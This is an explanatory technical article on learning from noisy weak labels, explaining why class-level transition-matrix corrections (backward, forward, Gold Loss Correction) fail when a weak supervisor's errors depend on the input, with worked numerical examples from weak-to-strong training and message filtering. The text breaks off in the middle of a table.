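# Why class-level noise models miss the input-dependent errors of weak models

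## Weak labels and the class-level matrix used to correct them

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes, such as messages into harmful and safe. It learns from labeled examples. Because expert labels are expensive, developers often use cheaper ones from crowd workers, search-engine keywords or another model, and accept that some will be wrong. These errors are called label noise, and the theory of learning from noisy labels dates back to the 1980s.

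A common way to correct weak labels is to measure how often the weak labeler mistakes each class for each other class, put these rates in a matrix, and use the matrix to adjust the training of the new model. This provably recovers what clean labels would have taught, provided that the mistakes within each class are random. That condition is doubtful when the labeler is a small model. Small models tend to fail on particular inputs, often hard or unusual ones, and a larger model trained on their labels can learn these errors along with the task.

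### The weak-to-strong setting

A weak supervisor is a person or a less capable model that provides labels, called weak labels, for training a more capable model, the strong student. Gold labels, which the developer trusts to be correct, are usually scarce.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made an experiment of this arrangement at OpenAI. They wanted to know how people might supervise models that outperform them, and let a small model stand in for the people. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on gold labels and had it label fresh examples. Then they fine-tuned a large model on those weak labels and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same large model on gold labels, which gave a ceiling. The student regularly beat its supervisor, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization. Their measure of it is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

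PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. GPT-4 reached about the same PGR on language tasks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model.

PGR is still in use. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference dataset and got a PGR of 0.23, while a team of AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. Some papers use a similar formula that behaves differently. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), for example, measures recovery from the student's accuracy before training instead of the supervisor's accuracy. In one of its tests, the supervisor scored 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8%, the student trained on randomly chosen weak labels 74.7%, and a student trained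 on gold labels 81.2%. Its formula gives a recovery of 12%, while the PGR formula gives 83%. A student can therefore get a high PGR just because it was already much better than its supervisor before training.

The number of gold labels varies a good deal between projects. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), the weak model learned from 8,000 gold examples and then labeled up to 50,500 new ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues assume gold labels only for a related task, such as easier mathematics problems, and none for the target task.

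### Noise that depends on the class, and noise that depends on the input

Write *x* for an input, *y* for its true label and *ỹ* for the weak label. A flip rate is the probability that a wrong label replaces the true one. Under class-conditional noise the flip rates depend only on the true class:

P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) = P(ỹ = j | y = i) = T(i, j), for every x

The numbers T(i, j) form the transition matrix, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that an item of true class *i* receives label *j*. Each row adds up to one. (Some authors write the matrix the other way round, with true classes in the columns.) Here is an invented matrix for a weak model that screens messages:

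| True class | Weak label "harmful" | Weak label "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Safe | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Under instance-dependent noise the flip rates also vary with the input, so that every *x* has a matrix of its own:

P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) = T(i, j; x)

The table above fits a weak model that misses each harmful message with probability 0.3. It fits equally well a model that catches every open threat and misses every sarcastic one, if sarcastic threats make up 30% of the harmful messages. The second model makes a systematic error, which is a mistake that recurs on inputs that share a feature and so can be predicted from the input. A group of inputs that share a describable feature, such as the sarcastic threats, is called a slice. Slice discovery is the automatic search for slices on which a model's error rate is unusually high.

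In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) show how such errors arise. They degrade images step by step and have a pool of classifiers label them. As the contrast of one dog photograph drops, the fur and snout disappear, leaving an outline like a black cat's, and "cat" becomes the plausible label. In other dog photographs from the same dataset, the snout stays visible and the label is still "dog".

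A deterministic model is the extreme case of input-dependent error, since its flip rate on any single input is either 0 or 1. A class-level matrix can describe such a model only if the inputs the model gets wrong look to the student like a random draw from the class. Burns and colleagues did not think their weak labels met this condition. They called the errors "instance-dependent" and much harder to address than uniform label noise.

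In 1988, Angluin and Laird proposed a single flip rate for all labels. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allowed a different rate for each of two classes and proved that learning could still succeed. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, gave a corrected loss for flip rates that vary with the input and showed that it reduces to the 2013 formula when the rates don't vary with the input.

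### Backward and forward correction

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, which measures how badly a prediction fits a label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. Loss correction uses the transition matrix to change the loss so that training on noisy labels moves the model toward predicting the clean ones. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) presents two ways to do this for neural networks with any number of classes.

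Backward correction, which extends the 2013 method, works on the loss. For each training item one computes the loss against every possible label, not just the observed one, and multiplies this list by the inverse of the matrix, T⁻¹. With the message matrix, the corrected losses come out as follows:

- weak label "harmful": 1.5 × loss(harmful) − 0.5 × loss(safe)
- weak label "safe": 1.17 × loss(safe) − 0.17 × loss(harmful)

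A truly harmful message gets the weak label "harmful" with probability 0.7 and "safe" with probability 0.3. Averaging the two lines with those weights cancels the loss(safe) terms and leaves exactly one loss(harmful), which is the loss a gold label would have given. The same happens for safe messages. In general, averaging over the noise multiplies the corrected losses by T, which cancels the T⁻¹ used in the correction. The corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the clean loss at every input, and the model that minimizes the expected corrected loss also minimizes the expected clean loss. The cancellation at each input depends on the weights 0.7 and 0.3 being correct there, which follows from the class-conditional assumption.

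Because of the minus signs, the corrected loss can be negative. If the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.8 and the weak label agrees, the loss is −0.47, and it falls without limit as the model grows more confident. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) leave backward correction out of their main analysis in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* because of this instability.

Forward correction works on the prediction and inverts nothing:

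1. The model outputs its probabilities for the true classes, say 0.8 harmful and 0.2 safe.
2. The training code passes them through the matrix to predict the weak label. The probability of the weak label "harmful" is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.
3. Cross-entropy compares this second prediction with the weak label that the supervisor actually gave.
4. After training, the developer drops the matrix and uses the probabilities from step 1.

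The proof uses the fact that average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the real frequencies of the labels. Let η(x) be the true class probabilities at input *x*. Under class-conditional noise, the weak labels have frequencies Tᵀη(x), where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. Passing the model's prediction p(x) through the matrix gives Tᵀp(x). The average loss is therefore lowest when Tᵀp(x) = Tᵀη(x), and if T has an inverse, this holds only when p(x) = η(x). For example, the supervisor labels a certainly harmful message "harmful" 70% of the time, and the model's prediction becomes 70% after passing through the matrix only if it gives "harmful" a probability of one.

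This guarantee is weaker than the backward one, because the two losses share only their minimizer and the network has to be flexible enough to reach it. Forward correction still did better in most of the tests. Patrini and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and flipped 60% of the labels in certain classes to a similar class, such as trucks to automobiles. A 14-layer network reached 57.6% accuracy with no correction. With the true matrix, it reached 75.2% with backward correction and 84.5% with forward correction, compared with 87.8% when trained on clean labels. They suspected that backward correction did worse for numerical reasons, since the weights in its loss can differ by orders of magnitude.

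The gains were much smaller on labels with natural errors. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs from online shops, accuracy was 68.94% with no correction, 69.13% with backward correction and 69.84% with forward correction, even though the matrix was estimated from 50,000 curated labels. The artificial flips followed the class-conditional rule by construction, whereas the clothing labels need not follow it, but we cannot tell from this experiment whether that is why the gains shrank.

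Both theorems also concern averages over unlimited data. Feng and colleagues used forward correction with the exact matrix and trained for a long time on a finite dataset. Accuracy rose early, then fell to the level of a network trained without correction. They attribute the drop to large networks' capacity to memorize individual noisy labels. A correct matrix therefore doesn't guarantee a good student, even when the noise has the form the method assumes.

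### Filling in the matrix

In practice, developers don't know the true matrix. Patrini and colleagues estimated it without gold labels, using anchor points. An anchor point is an input that belongs to one class with certainty, and the frequencies of the weak labels at that input are exactly that class's row of the matrix. Their procedure trains a network on the noisy labels, finds the input where the network gives the highest probability of class *i*, and copies the network's output at that input into row *i*. When they ran it, they used the input at the 97th percentile of that probability instead of the highest.

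The row then depends on a single prediction, and the method can fail. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, forward correction with 60% of labels flipped reached 68.4% accuracy using the true matrix and 15.9% using the estimated one, slightly below the 17.1% reached without correction. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) replace the single input with a group of inputs that very probably belong to the class, and count the noisy labels in the group (*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*). They prove error bounds for this estimate, which they believe are the first for a finite sample. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, up to a small bias.

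A few gold labels make the estimate much easier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, built Gold Loss Correction on them:

1. Train a network on the weak labels with the ordinary loss. Its output at *x* estimates P(ỹ | x), the probability of each weak label at that input.
2. For each class *i*, run the network on the gold items of that class and average its outputs. The average is row *i* of the matrix.
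3. Train a new network, with forward correction on the weakly labeled items and the ordinary loss on the gold items.

Suppose three gold messages are harmful and the first network gives the weak label "harmful" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 on them. These average 0.7, so the matrix row for harmful messages is 0.7 and 0.3. The row keeps only the average, so the difference between the second message and the third is lost.

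Step 2 assumes that the weak label is independent of the true label given the input, so that P(ỹ | y, x) = P(ỹ | x). A weak model meets this assumption exactly, because it labels each input without access to the true label. Hendrycks and colleagues also proved that the assumption holds whenever each input has only one correct label. The averaging therefore gives sound class-wide rates even for a labeler with systematic errors. Step 3 applies those rates to every input alike. This relies on the class-conditional assumption, which is easy to confuse with the first but states that the weak label is independent of the input given the true label.

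The method did well on artificial noise. On CIFAR-10, with gold labels for 5% of the training set and corrupted labels flipped to one other class, its test error, summarized over corruption strengths from zero to one, was 6.6%, compared with 38.6% for forward correction with an estimated matrix and 53.3% for no correction. In a similar test on CIFAR-100, knowing the true matrix would have lowered the error by less than one further percentage point. The gains were smaller on labels sampled from a weak classifier.

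### Why one matrix for all inputs was attractive

A matrix for *K* classes has K(K − 1) free entries, because each row adds up to one. A yes-or-no task therefore has two, and a ten-class task has 90. Without the class-level assumption, each input has its own matrix, which must usually be estimated from a single weak label. Feng and colleagues describe identifying instance-dependent noise as generally ill-posed without strong assumptions.

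A class-level matrix has few entries, so estimating it takes few gold labels. If the developer counts mistakes on 100 gold items of a class, an estimated flip rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, whatever the size of the pool or the kind of input. Gold Loss Correction reduced the error on CIFAR-10 somewhat even when only 1% of the labels were gold.

Loss correction was also attractive because it came with guarantees. Natarajan and colleagues bounded how far a model trained with the corrected loss can fall short of the best one. The part of the bound that reflects the flexibility of the model class is proportional to 1 / (1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two flip rates. This factor is 1.7 for rates of 30% and 10%, and 10 for rates of 45% and 45%. The correction also works with any network architecture because it changes only the loss.

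Patrini and colleagues, who were proponents of the class-level model, called it an approximation of real corruption. They considered it useful where classes, such as dog breeds, are so alike that non-experts confuse them regardless of the image, and they left instance-dependent noise as an open question. De Juan and colleagues still describe the model as standard and cite evidence that it works in practice even where the noise may vary between inputs. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains its model using forward correction with a transition matrix. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same kind of matrix to language models that grade other models' answers, and in a simulation it estimates the matrix from 200 items with known answers. When there are many grades or some are rare, it suggests merging categories or imposing a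 simpler structure on the matrix.

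## What a single matrix does when errors depend on the input

Suppose a weak supervisor sorts 2,000 items, 1,000 from class 1 and 1,000 from class 0. In each class, 800 items are easy, and the supervisor mislabels 5% of them. The other 200 are hard, and it mislabels 60% of them. That makes 40 + 120 = 160 wrong labels per class, a flip rate of 16%. A developer who checks a sample against gold labels will find this rate and put it in the transition matrix.

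The class-level frequencies don't reveal the problem. De Juan and colleagues, for example, require each weak label to appear more often on items of its own class than on items of any other class. Here the frequencies are 84% and 16%, so the condition easily holds. Among the hard items alone, they are 40% and 60%, so it fails.

### Inverting the matrix

Let μ be the flip rate of class 1 and ν the flip rate of class 0. Call the probability that an item's weak label is 1 its noisy probability, and the probability that its true label is 1 its clean probability. A weak label of 1 comes either from a true 1 that survived or from a true 0 that flipped:

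noisy = (1 − μ) × clean + ν × (1 − clean)

Solving for the clean probability gives the two-class inversion:

clean = (noisy − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that the first equation holds at every input if μ and ν are that input's own flip rates. The class-level method uses the same μ and ν for every input. For more than two classes, the equivalent step multiplies the list of noisy probabilities by the inverse of the transposed matrix (*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*, 2019).

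Suppose that each item has one correct label and that the student has learned the noisy probability of each group exactly. The inversion then gives these values:

| Item | Noisy probability | Inverted with the class rate, 16% | Inverted with the group's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, class 1 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 1 |
| Hard, class 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Hard, class 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Easy, class 0 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0 |

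For an easy class-1 item, correcting with the class rate gives (0.95 − 0.16) / 0.68, or about 1.16, which is not a valid probability. For a hard one, it gives (0.40 − 0.16) / 0.68, or about 0.35, which still favors class 0 and is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.40. Correcting the hard item with its true local rate of 60% gives (0.40 − 0.60) / (1 − 1.2) = 1, the correct value.

If the same 160 errors were scattered at random over each class, every class-1 item would have a noisy probability of 0.84, and the inversion would give (0.84 − 0.16) / 0.68, which is exactly 1. Both supervisors have the same accuracy and the same matrix, but the correction is exact for this supervisor and wrong at every input for the earlier one. Averaging hides the difference, because the inverted values of 1.16 and 0.35 in the table average to exactly 1 over all 1,000 class-1 items.

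### What the correction leaves in the loss

The inverted values in the table also appear as weights in training. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, shows that backward correction amounts to training with the inverted value as the label, and caps that label at 0 or 1 when it falls outside this range. Without the cap, the average corrected loss on an easy class-1 item is 1.16 × loss(1) − 0.16 × loss(0). With cross-entropy, even this average has no lower limit. On a hard class-1 item, the average is 0.35 × loss(1) + 0.65 × loss(0), so training pushes the model mostly toward the wrong class.

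Forward correction keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The 16% matrix can produce a noisy probability of at most 0.84, so on easy class-1 items, where the weak label is class 1 with probability 0.95, the best available prediction is 1. On hard class-1 items, the best prediction is again 0.35.

A general formula covers all these cases. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, work on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and ask what happens when such a model learns from noisy judgments. Let ρ(x) be the flip rate of input *x* given its true class. The weak label is right with probability 1 − ρ(x) and wrong with probability ρ(x), so the expected loss on weak labels is, averaged over the items:

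noisy loss = clean loss + ρ(x) × [loss(wrong label) − loss(true label)]

The second term is the harm from the noise. Where ρ(x) is above one half, the wrong label has more weight in the loss than the true one, and Pan and colleagues warn that the model then memorizes the corrupted judgments.

Putting the backward-corrected loss into the same calculation shows how much of this term a class-level matrix removes. For an item of class 1:

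corrected loss = clean loss + [(ρ(x) − μ) / (1 − μ − ν)] × [loss(wrong label) − loss(true label)]

If every input has the class's flip rate, ρ(x) − μ is zero and only the clean loss remains. In the example, the factor multiplying the gap between the two losses is −0.16 on easy items and +0.65 on hard ones. These contributions cancel over the class only if the gap is, on average, the same for easy and hard items, as it is for a student that gives every item of a class the same prediction. Once the student learns to treat hard items differently, the contributions no longer cancel, and the leftover term lowers the loss when the student gets hard items wrong.

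### One cut-off for every input

A classifier usually picks class 1 when its clean probability is above one half. Putting the inversion into that rule gives

(noisy − ν) / (1 − μ − ν) > 1/2

and, provided that μ + ν is below 1, this is the same as

noisy > (1 − μ + ν) / 2

For two classes, the matrix affects decisions only by moving the cut-off on the noisy probability, and the new cut-off is the same for every input. Natarajan and colleagues derived this cut-off and built a second correction method on it, which weights errors on the two weak labels differently without inverting a matrix. They point out that a developer can use this method without knowing the flip rates, because it has only one number to tune.

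When the two flip rates are equal, the cut-off is one half and the correction changes no decisions. In the example, the student gets every easy item right and every hard item wrong, with or without the matrix. Its accuracy is 80%, below the supervisor's 84%, so the performance gap recovered is −0.25 with a ceiling of 100%. If the supervisor's errors had been random, the student would have scored 100%, again with or without the matrix.

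No other single cut-off fixes this, because the hard class-1 items, at 0.40, would have to lie above it and the hard class-0 items, at 0.60, below it. The best a single cut-off can do is misclassify only one of these two groups. A cut-off of 0.2 assigns all the hard items to class 1 and reaches 90% accuracy, but the formula gives no reason to choose it.

Unequal error rates move the cut-off. With the message-screening matrix from earlier, where the supervisor misses 30% of harmful messages and flags 10% of safe ones, the cut-off drops to 0.4. A harmful message that the supervisor flags 45% of the time is then classified correctly, but a safe message flagged just as often becomes a mistake. Sarcastic threats that the supervisor always misses have a noisy probability of 0, so they are still misclassified.

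Because of the cut-off, the answer for one item also depends on how many similar items there are. Suppose that class 0 had no errors. With 200 hard items in class 1, the cut-off would be 0.42, so the hard items, at 0.40, would be misclassified. With 300, the flip rate of class 1 would be 21.5% and the cut-off 0.39, so they would be classified correctly.

With three or more classes, a matrix can do more than shift one cut-off, but it still gives the same corrected probabilities to any two inputs with the same noisy probabilities, even if their true classes differ.

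All of this applies to a flexible student with ample data, which can learn the noisy probability at each input separately. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* attaches the same condition to its results, which may fail for a restricted set of models. A small model, or one trained on few items, has to accept errors on some inputs to avoid errors on others, so changing the loss can change its decisions even if the flip rates are equal.

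Ordinary training can differ greatly from this ideal. Hendrycks and colleagues also ran their CIFAR-10 tests with labels replaced uniformly at random. In that case the matrix treats all ten classes alike and should not change which class ranks first. Forward correction with an estimated matrix still cut the error, summarized over all corruption strengths, from 31.9% to 9.1%. The likely reason is that a network trained on 50,000 images memorizes individual wrong labels, which a student with unlimited data would average out. A class-level correction can therefore help against random errors for reasons unrelated to the cut-off.

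### Flip rates below, near and above one half

A student's learning at an input depends on the flip rate there. If the rate is below one half, most weak labels at that input are right, and a flexible student needs no correction to learn the right answer. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves this for flip rates that vary by input, as long as both classes have the same rate at each input. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) starts from the same fact for a single rate across all inputs. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) gives the broadest version. It calls noise class-preserving if the most probable weak label at each input is also the most probable true label. This is the weakest condition under which the best classifier for noisy labels is always the best for clean ones.

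The noise rate at which the true label stops being the most common is one half only when all errors go to a single wrong class. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculate that with ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the true label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. They add that the worst kind of noise always depends on the input, so tests with input-independent noise give optimistic results.

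Even when the local flip rate is below one half, it matters if the developer wants a cut-off other than one half on the clean probability. Suppose a message filter should flag anything with at least a 20% chance of being harmful. By a formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, the right cut-off on the noisy probability is 0.23 where the flip rate is 5% and 0.38 where it is 30%. A single matrix with a 16% flip rate gives a cut-off of about 0.30 in both places.

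When the flip rate is near one half, the weak labels carry almost no information about the true class. At exactly one half, items of both classes have a 50% chance of receiving the label 1, and the inversion divides by zero. Knowing the local flip rate helps only a little in this range. At 45%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of 3 percentage points in the noisy probability becomes an error of 30 points in the clean one.

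Correcting these errors takes more data from the same part of the input space, and the amount needed grows quickly with the flip rate. For a group of similar items with independently drawn weak labels, Liu bounds the probability that loss correction using the group's own flip rates beats memorizing the labels. For the bound to guarantee a probability of 95%, the group needs 8 items if the flip rate is 5% and about 600 if it is 45%. Errors on the rarest kinds of input are therefore the hardest to correct, even with a perfect local matrix.

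Where the local flip rate is above one half, most weak labels are wrong, and adding more of them makes the student more confident in the wrong answer. In the example, the student gives the hard items a 60% probability of belonging to the wrong class, and the 16% correction raises this to 65%. Correcting the error requires reversing the decision, which the local flip rates can do in two ways. If only class 1 has a high rate, for example 60% against 0% for class 0, the local cut-off drops to 0.2, so a noisy probability of 0.40 is classified correctly. If both classes have a rate of 60%, as in the hard items, the rates add up to more than 1, and the negative denominator in the inversion reverses the decision.

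Theorems about input-dependent noise usually rule out local flip rates that add up to more than 1. Pan and colleagues, who estimate flip rates separately for each input, base their guarantee on the assumption that the two rates add up to less than 1 everywhere, and Im and Grigas assume the same. On the hard items in the example, the rates add up to 1.2. Although the algebra gave the right answer of 1 in the table, a class-1 item with a flip rate of 60% and a class-0 item with a flip rate of 40% both have a 0.40 probability of getting weak label 1, so no number of weak labels will tell them apart.

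### A weak model that always gives its top answer

So far the supervisor's errors have had some randomness within each group. In practice, a weak model often reports its most probable class. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical study of weak-to-strong training, defines the weak label as the sign of the weak model's output, with positive for one class and negative for the other. This is the deterministic case mentioned earlier, where the flip rate at each input is either 0 or 1.

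The rates of 5% and 60% now describe only groups, because the supervisor always gets the same items wrong. In a class of 1,000, these are 40 of the 800 easy items and 120 of the 200 hard ones. For a student that learns each item separately, the noisy probability is therefore always 0 or 1. Inverting the matrix with the overall error rate of 16% turns these values into −0.24 and 1.24, and capping returns them to 0 and 1, so the corrected label is the same as the weak label.

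The flip rate that the student effectively faces therefore depends on which items it can tell apart. Here are three idealized students trained on the same labels:

| What the student can tell apart | Noisy probabilities that it learns | Accuracy (supervisor: 84%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two classes | 0.84 and 0.16 | 100% |
| The classes, and hard items from easy ones | 0.95, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.05 | 80% |
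| Every single item | 1 or 0 | 84% |

The 16% matrix changes no decision in any row. The class-level assumption holds for the student in the top row because it cannot distinguish the hard items from the rest of their class. The outcome is worst for the student that can distinguish hard items as a group but cannot pick out the ones the supervisor got right. Real students fall somewhere between these cases because a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest (Li and Cai, 2026, *Accuracy Is Not Value*).

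### Why more gold labels do not help the matrix

A developer can measure the matrix more precisely by using more gold data. *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data* (Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow, 2021) shows that if the developer counts weak labels on *n* gold items of a class, the estimate of a matrix entry M is right on average and has a variance of M(1 − M) / n. For the 16% in the example, the standard error is 3.7 percentage points with 100 gold items per class and 0.4 points with 10,000.

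Sampling error in the estimated error rate shrinks as gold labels accumulate, but the bias does not. Even an exact measurement of 16% is 11 points too high for the easy items and 44 points too low for the hard ones, which gives a root-mean-square error of 22 points over the class. Sampling error from 100 gold items raises this to 22.3 points. If the estimate is 12% or 20% instead of 16%, the inverted value for a hard class-1 item is 0.37 or 0.33, respectively, instead of 0.35.

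Hedderich and colleagues confirmed their formula on real weak labels as well as artificial ones, but they compared their estimates with the class-level matrix computed over the whole dataset. An estimate can match that matrix perfectly and still be far off for particular inputs. One of their datasets shows how this could happen. They labeled the words of Estonian texts as persons, places or organizations by looking them up in lists from Wikidata. They traced some of the errors to gaps in the lists and to names such as Tartu, which can be a city or a person. A name missing from the list is missed every time, but a class-wide rate spreads that error over all the names in the class.

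Adding weak labels has a similarly limited benefit. Im and Grigas bound how far a model trained on uncorrected weak labels can fall short of the best model. One part of their bound shrinks as the number of weak labels grows. The other, which they call irreducible error, is proportional to an upper limit on the local flip rates and doesn't depend on the number of weak labels.

Gold labels do help if the student trains on them directly, as in Gold Loss Correction. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this lets their method handle some input-dependent noise, although their experiments suggest that most of its gains come from the matrix. In the example, 80 of a class's 200 hard items have the right weak label and 120 have the wrong one. If every item counts equally and the 16% matrix corrects the weakly labeled ones, 28 hard gold items are enough for the student to learn the right class for hard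 items. A random gold sample needs about 140 items per class to include 28 hard ones, and it must be ten times larger if the weakly labeled pool is ten times larger. A developer who already knew which items were hard could collect gold labels for just 28 of them.

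## What theory says about learning from input-dependent errors

No single matrix can correct errors that depend on the input. Some of these errors are harmless, but others cannot be overcome by any method that learns only from weak labels. Theorems about learning from such errors differ mainly in what they assume about the flip rates.

### Noise that leaves the best classifier unchanged

A flexible student needs no correction if both classes share a flip rate f(x) below one half at every input. This follows from the equation

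noisy − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x)) × (clean − 1/2)

The noise moves every probability toward one half but never across it. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* uses this to bound the excess error of imperfect models, which is the amount by which a model's error rate exceeds the lowest one achievable. A model's excess error on true labels is at most 1 / (1 − 2f) times its excess error on weak labels, where f is now the highest flip rate at any input. This factor is 2.5 when the highest flip rate is 30% and 10 when it is 45%. A student that predicts the weak labels as well as possible therefore also predicts the true labels as well as possible, without anyone having to estimate a flip rate.

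The same paper cites a weaker bound by Ghosh and colleagues for a restricted set of models. If the best model in the set is wrong on 2% of inputs and no flip rate exceeds 40%, the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the weak labels is wrong on at most 2% / 0.2 = 10%. The bound covers only certain losses, such as a plain count of mistakes. Long and Servedio showed in 2008 that a linear model trained with the convex losses developers normally use can end up close to random guessing, even when the noise is purely random.

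*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that if some model in the set classifies every clean input correctly, learning under malicious label noise, where an adversary influences the errors, is statistically no harder than learning under random noise.

Some tasks need a ranking rather than a yes-or-no label, for example when reviewers read the most suspicious messages first. The weak labels can change this ranking even if each message's flip rate is below one half and the same for both true classes. Suppose each message's flip rate is half its probability of being harmful. A message that is 90% likely to be harmful then gets the weak label "harmful" 54% of the time, and one that is 70% likely gets it 56% of the time. Both rates are above one half, so both messages are still classified as harmful, but their order is reversed.

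*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves that the ranking does survive when the noise is consistent with the class boundary, which involves three conditions:

- The flip rates depend on the input only through a score that orders inputs the same way as the clean probability does.
- They peak where the true class is most uncertain and fall off on both sides.
- The flip rate of class 1 minus that of class 0 never rises as the score rises.

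The two rates must also add up to less than 1 at every input, but they need not be equal. Because the order is intact, a single cut-off on the noisy probability separates the classes correctly. This cut-off may not be one half, but a modest number of gold labels could be enough to find it.

The paper tested boundary noise on handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often for digits near the dividing line. With 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary least-squares regression still classified 94.5% of clean test digits correctly. Isotron, an algorithm that learns a linear score and a rising curve that maps scores to probabilities, reached 95.7% without being given the flip rates. With 45% flipped, least squares fell to 68.7% and Isotron to 80.9%.

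Boundary noise describes human annotators reasonably well, since they hesitate over borderline cases, but it fits weak models less well. A weak model that misses every sarcastic threat has a flip rate of 1 on those messages, which violates the conditions of all these theorems.

### The case for ignoring the noise

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, drop the assumption of equal flip rates and allow any number of classes. They start from a measure of how much the weak labels reveal at each input, the relative signal strength. With two classes it is

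signal strength = (noisy − 1/2) / (clean − 1/2), or 0 if this is negative

With more classes, the signal strength is the smallest ratio, across the other classes, of the most probable weak label's lead in probability to the most probable true class's lead over the same class. Suppose an input certainly belongs to class 2 and its weak label is class 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Class 2 leads classes 1 and 3 by 0.3 and 0.5 in the weak labels and by 1 in the truth, so the signal strength is 0.3. It is zero wherever the most probable weak label is the wrong class. If two classes share a flip rate f, it equals 1 − 2f for every input, except where both classes are equally likely to be the true one.

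Now suppose that the signal strength exceeds some value κ on all inputs except a share ε. Zhu and colleagues consider a student that simply picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the weak labels, with no correction at all. They prove that its expected excess error is at most about

ε + (1/κ) × √(V/n)

where *n* is the number of weak labels and V measures the flexibility of the model set, which has to contain the best predictor of the weak labels. The proof splits the inputs in two. Where the signal is strong, excess error on true labels is at most 1/κ times excess error on weak labels. Elsewhere the student might be wrong every time, which costs at most ε.

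They also prove that no method trained only on weak labels can guarantee much better. With K classes, the worst case for any method is at least (1 − 1/K) × ε, plus a term that shrinks as 1/(κ√n). In the proof, the weak labels in the low-signal region contain no information about the true class, so a learner can only guess among the K classes. More weak labels reduce only the second term, and reducing it to a given size takes a hundred times as many labels when κ is 0.1 as when κ is 1.

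In the example of 2,000 items, the signal strength is 0.9 on the easy items and zero on the hard ones, which make up 20% of the total. Ignoring the noise lowers accuracy by 20 points, and no method could guarantee a loss of less than 10 points on every problem of this kind.

The comparison assumes that the developer knows nothing about the noise beyond the promise. Suppose a supervisor misses 60% of harmful messages at random and never flags a safe one. The most probable weak label for every harmful message is "safe", so a student that ignores the noise learns to call everything safe. Correcting with the transition matrix fixes this completely, because the corrected probability that a harmful message is harmful is (0.4 − 0) / (1 − 0.6) = 1. The theorem is therefore a reason not to expect a correction to help when nothing is known about how the errors vary, but it doesn't count against loss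 correction where the class-level assumption holds.

Ignoring the noise is also risky when the true class is uncertain. Suppose that 55% of a certain kind of message is harmful, and that the supervisor misses 20% of the harmful ones and flags no safe ones. It then labels only 44% of them "harmful", so the best answer changes from "harmful" to "safe". Zhu and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the best classifier unchanged for every distribution of true labels only if it is symmetric at each input, meaning that all classes have the same flip rate there and errors spread evenly over the wrong classes. If every input has one correct label, it is enough for the noise to be class-preserving.

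In practice, memorizing noisy labels makes networks less accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 image network trained from scratch gets worse as noise increases. They propose freezing a network that learned its features without the noisy labels and fitting only a linear classifier on top. They tested this on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR photographs with labels from human annotators, using features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels. On the 100-class version, their method reached 83.2% accuracy, against 73.8% for the best competing method. On the noisiest ten-class labels, 40% of which are wrong, it reached 95.7%, slightly below the best competitor's 96.3%. Much of the gain probably comes from DINOv2, because they also found that the method's accuracy depends on how good the features are. The tests do support the claim that a simple classifier on good features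 loses little accuracy to this kind of noise.

### Two truths behind the same weak labels

Im and Grigas prove that no method can learn the best classifier from weak labels alone when the flip rates can depend on both the input and the class. They do this by describing two settings that produce the same data but have different best classifiers.

Here is their construction with numbers filled in. A message filter handles open threats, ordinary greetings and sarcastic messages, and the student cannot tell one sarcastic message from another. Out of 1,200 sarcastic messages:

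| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 800 | 400 |
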